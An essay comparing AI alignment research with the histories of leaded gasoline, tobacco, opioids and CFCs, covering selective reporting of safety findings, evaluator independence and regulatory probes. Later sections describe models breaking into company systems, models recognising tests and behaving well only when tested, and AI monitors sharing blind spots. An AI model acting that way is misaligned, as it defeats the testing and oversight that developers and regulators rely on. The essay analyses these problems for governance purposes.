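In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but OpenAI's o3 did well in many of the same tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of how often models invent facts, so they made few errors but were often unhelpful. Neither company's models did best on every test. But both companies had agreed to the exercise, and it covered only models that were already on sale. Tests by a competitor would be most useful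 before release, when the findings could still change the decision to release a model, but developers are least willing to share a model then.

### What individual cases can support

These cases show that some developers have published damaging findings when nothing obviously forced them to, and that some employees believe their companies restrict research for commercial reasons. They can't show how often either happens, because outsiders hear about suppressed work only when someone leaks it, and companies choose most of what they admit.

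Suppose one developer makes 12 serious findings in a year and publishes all of them, while another makes 60 and publishes 12. Outsiders see 12 findings from each and can't tell which company is hiding something. The second company could even look safer if it published only its 12 mildest findings. This would be selective reporting, even if every published result was accurate.

Leaks are poor evidence of how AI developers handle unwelcome safety findings. Employees with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters, and those who own shares in the company have a reason not to. If nothing leaks from a developer, it may have no such findings to hide, or its staff may be too loyal to disclose them.

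How much an admission could hurt a company is a somewhat better guide to its motives. Anthropic published its October report less than three weeks before it pitched its shares to investors, when bad news could have cost it money. But it had already briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved, so it could hardly have expected the matter to stay private. Admissions can also bring benefits, since a report that a model broke into a company's systems is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the model is.

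### Telling full disclosure from selective disclosure

Registering evaluations in advance would supply the missing total. Before testing a model, a developer would give an outside body a list of the tests, the number of runs and the results that would count as failures. Later, the developer would have to account for every test on the list.

In medicine, Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA records in 2008 to identify 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them (51%) positive. Journals had published 51 of the 74, and 48 of those articles (94%) presented the drug as effective. Nobody could have calculated the difference between those percentages without the FDA's list.

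A public list of AI tests could help developers train their models to pass them, so the outside body might need to keep the details sealed until testing finished. Registration would also miss problems that nobody was testing for, such as those OpenAI noticed during internal use in July. Such problems require a duty to report incidents.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet this and other laws. The act defines critical safety incidents as grave events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so it would probably not cover a false tip in a spam folder. A company subject only to this kind of rule can still choose which near misses to publish. In October 2026 a White House task force announced a broader requirement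 for AI companies to notify and fix incidents immediately.

Incidents that outsiders discover independently offer another way to check how much a developer reports. If outsiders found 20 incidents and the developer had already reported 15 of them, it might be reporting about three-quarters of all its incidents. The true share could be lower, because companies have more reason to report incidents that outsiders are likely to find anyway. This method also would not have worked for Anthropic's July disclosures, because the victims had noticed nothing.

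The most direct way to check how a company handled unwelcome safety findings is to compare its internal records with what it published. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that once rated cigarettes for tar, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an investigation that began in the summer.

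On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and that it warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

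Investigators who have both incident records and marketing materials can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time. Judge Kessler made a similar comparison for cigarette companies. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and misbehavior by a research model that no customer has used may not qualify. US law also generally keeps documents obtained this way confidential unless they come out in later proceedings. The tobacco companies' files reached the public through lawsuits and settlements, many of them decades after the companies wrote them.

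## Which features alignment research shares with the three cases

Ten structural features recur in the histories of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and prescription opioids. The table shows how fully each was present in those fields and is present in alignment research today. "Partly" means the feature affected only some of the research, or that people dispute the evidence for it.

| Feature | Lead | Tobacco | Opioids | Alignment |
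|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding dependence | Present: the industry paid for nearly all research for decades | Partly: public bodies and charities paid for the decisive studies | Present: makers paid for their drugs' trials and many of doctors' courses | Partly: developers wrote about a third of the safety papers in one large count |
| Researchers holding company posts | Present: Kehoe was also Ethyl's medical director | Partly: most grantees worked at universities | Partly: most advocates were practising doctors, but one joined Purdue | Present: developers employ many leading researchers |
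| Company control of material and data | Present: one industry-funded laboratory held most of the human data | Partly: companies hid internal studies, but anyone could survey smokers | Partly: companies held trial records, but overdose deaths were public | Present: developers control unreleased models, logs and training records |
| Burden of proof on critics | Present: sales continued until someone proved harm | Present: companies called the harm unproven for decades | Partly: the FDA required evidence before sale, but not of long-term safety | Partly: US commitments are voluntary, but the European Commission can test models |
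| Insensitive tests | Present: few volunteers, all adults, and no tests of reasoning | Present: smoking machines did not puff as people do | Present: trials were short or kept only patients who tolerated the drug | Present: OpenAI's tests missed failures that its staff later saw |
| Exposed baseline | Present: comparison groups already carried lead | Absent: researchers could find people who had never smoked | Partly: some placebo patients may have been in withdrawal | Partly: comparing a new model with an older one can hide a fault they share |
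| Costs to dissenters | Present: Needleman faced misconduct charges from industry witnesses | Partly: the council played down one grantee's finding but let him publish | Present: medical boards could punish doctors for undertreating pain | Partly: OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for disputed reasons |
| Official bodies using the same experts | Present: industry scientists helped write the National Academy's 1972 report | Partly: the 1964 US committee avoided this, but British officials did not | Present: medical boards took industry money and echoed industry-funded definitions | Partly: companies and evaluators recruit from one small community |
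| Slow and diffuse harm | Present: millions of children each lost a few IQ points | Present: cancer appeared decades after the first cigarette | Partly: addiction grew slowly, but overdoses were sudden | Partly: small errors could add up unnoticed, but break-ins are sudden |
| Selective reporting | Present: GM promised reassuring results before the tests ended | Present: companies denied in public what they accepted in private | Present: Purdue kept promoting a study after finding withdrawal cases it had missed | Partly: staff allege blocked papers, but developers also publish damaging results |

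Lead research had all ten features in full. Tobacco research had only four, and it was the field where most experts reached the right answer despite the industry. Alignment research has three in full and seven in part. The totals are a poor measure of danger because they count a badly designed smoking machine as much as control of a whole field's money.

Alignment research most closely resembles the older cases in that companies control the data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers have the fullest information about their own models' abilities and risks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how relying on a company for such information can go wrong. Academics in a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data, then produced several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences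 were missing. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

During a later study of the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. Reviewers didn't know about them, so they couldn't account for the platform having less harmful content than usual. Both examples concern social media, but an AI developer has the same control over its usage logs.

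The same paper suggests how AI research could end up with an exposed baseline. Researchers often study social media by asking some users to stop for a few weeks, because almost everyone has used it. Any harm that took years to build up would still be present both in those who stopped and in those who didn't. As chatbots become part of daily life, studies of their effects will have the same difficulty.

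### Which features mattered most

Smoking research had public and charitable funding, and anyone could ask people whether they smoked and count how many died. Experts turned against the industry within about 15 years of the 1950 studies. Lead research had almost no independent funding and little data from outside one laboratory, and about 40 years passed between the 1925 conference and Clair Patterson's paper.

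The period for smoking runs from strong evidence to an official verdict, while the period for lead runs from the first warnings to the first strong evidence, so the two aren't quite comparable. But most of the delay over lead came before anyone outside the industry had done the research, which makes independent funding the most important feature on the list.

Outside researchers were free to measure lead in blood or street air, so they lacked data largely because they lacked money. Funding alone does not solve this problem in AI research, because a foundation can pay a hundred researchers and still be unable to buy them a developer's training records.

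The opioid case shows that money and public data can exist without anyone using them to study the right question. Data on overdose deaths were public, yet no agency ran a trial like SPACE in the 1990s. One likely reason is that the experts agencies would have consulted thought the question was settled. The influence of the same few experts on official bodies should therefore also rank high.

All three fields had insensitive tests and selective reporting, so these can't explain why smoking research did better. The burden of proof seems to have affected policy more than expert opinion. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) recount in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* that governments then took advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry, and relied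 mainly on voluntary agreements. The 1972 agreement provided for hints on packs such as "leave a long stub". Health warnings did not become compulsory until 1991.

S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott (2025) quotes him in *Smokescreen*, which argues that governments shouldn't wait for clear proof of harm from AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) asks readers to guess which of several quotations came from recent debates about AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The similar wording doesn't make the argument about AI wrong, since asking for more evidence is sometimes reasonable. Hiscott's proposal partly avoids the dispute by requiring developers to register models and document risky behaviour, which would produce the missing evidence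 without banning anything.

This ranking is tentative, because smoking also differed from lead in ways unrelated to funding. Smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer many times over, while lead lowered each child's IQ by a few points. The larger effect was easier to detect, and people who had never smoked made a clear comparison group. Three cases also can't separate the effects of ten features. Still, alignment research today looks more like smoking research in its funding and more like lead research in its access to data.

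### Three failures chosen because they failed

A critic could object that the three cases prove little, since historians study them because they went wrong. Suppose companies pay for most of the safety research on 1,000 products, and 10 of those products turn out to cause serious harm that the research missed. Anyone who studied only those 10 would find funding dependence in every case, but a new product with the same kind of funding would have only a 1% chance of being another such failure. Finding out whether the funding raised the risk at all would also require knowing the failure rate among products with independent research.

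Nobody has made that count. Legg and colleagues' review of eight industries can't provide it because it covered only studies of corporate influence. They did check whether hostility to industry might explain their results. Five of their 68 publications had authors who declared ties to the industries they wrote about, and these five described much the same tactics as the rest. This is weak evidence that the review describes the tactics accurately, but it doesn't show how common they are.

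Some of the other evidence does not come from cases chosen because they went wrong. The count of passive-smoking reviews included those that found harm and those that didn't, and reviewers with industry ties were still more likely to reach conclusions favourable to the industry. The model of industrial selection shows how this can happen even when researchers are honest. The three histories show that a mistaken consensus can last for decades under these conditions, but not how likely that is. A fairer test would include a case that had many of the same features and ended better.

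### Why DuPont gave up chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. General Motors developed both CFCs and leaded gasoline in its laboratories in the 1920s, and DuPont, which had also made tetraethyl lead, became the largest producer of CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

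*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a response by DuPont much like Ethyl's. DuPont and other companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research. DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for answers and warned of the cost of acting too soon. It also pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Like Kehoe's promise in 1925, the pledge did not specify who would judge the evidence.

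Consumers and regulators soon drove CFCs out of most American aerosols, but DuPont resisted further limits. When estimates of future ozone loss fell in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard but supported worldwide limits on emissions. It thought substitutes could be ready in about five years if there were incentives to make them.

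Even then DuPont opposed a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's paper on the company. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within about a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

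DuPont said it had based its decision on the science, and one executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had made the commercial decision in 1986. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Forecasts put the price of substitutes at five to ten times that of CFCs, and fewer companies would be able to make them. But customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. It also preferred an international treaty to stricter American rules.

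Even so, DuPont was taking a risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away and that foreign companies were working on them too. Congress later taxed DuPont's extra profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

Like the three failures, the CFC case had industry-funded research, company scientists in influential positions and a burden of proof on critics, so these features do not make a bad outcome inevitable. McFarland worked for DuPont and still recommended cutting production. The important differences were that scientists outside the industry measured the damage, stricter regulation was likely, and the largest producer expected to profit from the replacement. By contrast, Ethyl's whole business was a lead additive, and anyone could sell the main alternatives,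 such as alcohol.

The CFC case is also a single example, chosen because it succeeded, and that success took 14 years. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case study, asks why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. An AI developer would be in DuPont's position if it had a safer kind of system that would sell only after regulation removed the riskier kind. No developer can yet show that it has such a system, because there is no established test of whether a highly capable model is aligned.

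### Developers warn about their own products

The most obvious difference from tobacco is that AI developers say publicly that their product could be catastrophic, while no cigarette company did anything similar in 1954. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies called for slowing development, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Some critics think warnings about AI serve the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control AI. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 paused their own work. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, goes further and thinks AI companies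 are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did.

Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He overstates Geoffrey Hinton's independence when he says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, since he also says Hinton had to leave Google before he could campaign full-time. Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell a product, although a company can profit from a sincere belief.

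Experiments have tested part of the critics' claim. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich studied how different accounts of AI's risks affected more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Dramatic warnings did not reduce participants' concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how the warnings affect research funding and regulators' attention.

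*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that the critics must establish several separate steps. For example, if executives have too much influence over regulation, critics must show that talk of extinction gave them that influence and that this drew attention away from current harms. A study of 100 news stories about AI policy, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, found 249 instances of corporate influence. The dominant message was the old claim that regulation stifles innovation. So Kayser-Bril is probably wrong that warnings have replaced the usual lobbying.

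DuPont's behaviour also shows that a company's motive doesn't determine whether its warning is true. DuPont wanted limits on CFCs partly for profit, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

However, developers' warnings about future AI systems protect less against a reassuring consensus than they seem to. Lead is a closer comparison here than tobacco, whose manufacturers denied its dangers. Kehoe never denied that concentrated tetraethyl lead was deadly. He became the leading authority partly by making dangerous factories safer, and people then trusted him about exhaust in the street. A developer could likewise warn sincerely about future systems and be wrong that the model it sells today is safe enough.

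### Researchers who joined out of concern

Many alignment researchers took up the subject because they feared AI, whereas few people joined a cigarette company to warn the public about smoking. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to work at a leading AI company, notes that these companies were mostly founded by safety-conscious people. Some employees say privately that they would speak out if they saw an imminent danger.

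Sincerity did not protect the older fields from industry influence. Doctors who promoted opioids, for example, often wanted to relieve suffering. Sincere alignment researchers can also face pressure inside a company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers who expect the company to refuse publication may choose another topic from the start.

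Staff departures can also change a company's research. Alexander describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Both could then warn the public freely. But if the most worried people keep leaving, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with the company's approach even if nobody has changed their mind, which is the same effect that industrial selection has.

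Concern can also lead researchers to exaggerate danger. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes researchers who suspect that their worried colleagues read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour. Many of these colleagues share friends, funders and offices. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that these ties bring effective altruism too close to the AI companies. A small, close community may exaggerate one danger and overlook another, so it needs checks by outsiders however sincere its members are.

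### A disaster that would hit the companies too

A shared danger restrains a company's managers only if they believe in it. The lead industry's managers and their families breathed the same air as other people, yet the industry kept selling leaded gasoline. An AI company has a reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy it along with everyone else, but a reassuring consensus would remove its managers' belief in that danger.

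Even a company that understood the danger might do too little about it. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut its probability by half a percentage point. The precaution is worth 0.005 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million, to them, and they would save money by skipping it. The gap would be larger if they expected a competitor to cause the same disaster anyway.

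*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model to several others that build products on it. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. But competition generally leads the companies building the products to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model covers everyday problems such as toxic content and misinformation, and its results might not apply to a global catastrophe.

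### Tests by rivals and governments

The best argument against the comparison is probably that competitors, non-profit groups and the UK AI Security Institute all test AI models, whereas one laboratory dominated lead research. The institute has already published results that embarrassed developers. In 1940, no public body outside the lead industry's influence was doing comparable work.

Competitors are a weaker check than they seem. AI companies have a strong incentive to show that a rival's model is worse than their own, but they all benefit if people believe such models are safe enough to sell. Cigarette companies competed for the same smokers and still signed the "Frank Statement" together.

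In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of non-profit AI evaluators. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, and found that many share donors and former employees with AI companies. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the charities that paid for "independent" tests of oil companies. His argument is about whether the public can trust this arrangement, and he gives no example of an evaluator changing a result.

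In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also sells services built on Claude, appears to fail the second condition. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's more detailed standard doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop an evaluator from worrying about losing future access. An evaluator could meet every formal condition and still soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

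The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but its point about timing is correct.

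### Features found only in AI

Apollo also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the limits of testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Low-tar cigarettes also did better on smoking machines than in ordinary use, but smokers, rather than the product being tested, caused that difference, and researchers could discover it by studying smokers.

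Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then

observed rate = 2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%

In 10,000 tests, the developer would see about 20 cases of misbehaviour instead of 200. Running 100,000 tests would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. In the models of selective reporting, larger studies protected the scientists, but they would not help here. The developer would need tests that the AI can't distinguish from real work, or a way to examine its internal calculations.

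AI models also do part of the research on their own safety. For example, Anthropic had Claude review millions of transcripts in its search for break-ins. No human team could have read that many, so most would probably have gone unread otherwise. But a model may miss the same problems in another copy's behaviour that it would miss in its own. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they have exactly the same blind spots. Using another company's model should help, although models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots. People could also recheck a random sample to get some idea of how much the reviewers miss.

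The older harms developed slowly enough for society to correct its mistakes. Blood lead fell once refiners removed lead from gasoline, and many smokers quit in time to avoid cancer. Even the quickest correction took more than a decade, but Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The Kehoe rule would be useless against a takeover, because people might no longer be able to stop it by the time critics could show actual harm.

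Harm that happens quickly can also make mistakes easier to correct, if people survive it. The Hugging Face break-in led to an outside investigation within weeks, whereas children lost IQ points to lead for decades before anyone measured the loss. A series of visible accidents could prevent a reassuring consensus about AI from forming, provided the first serious one was small enough to recover from.
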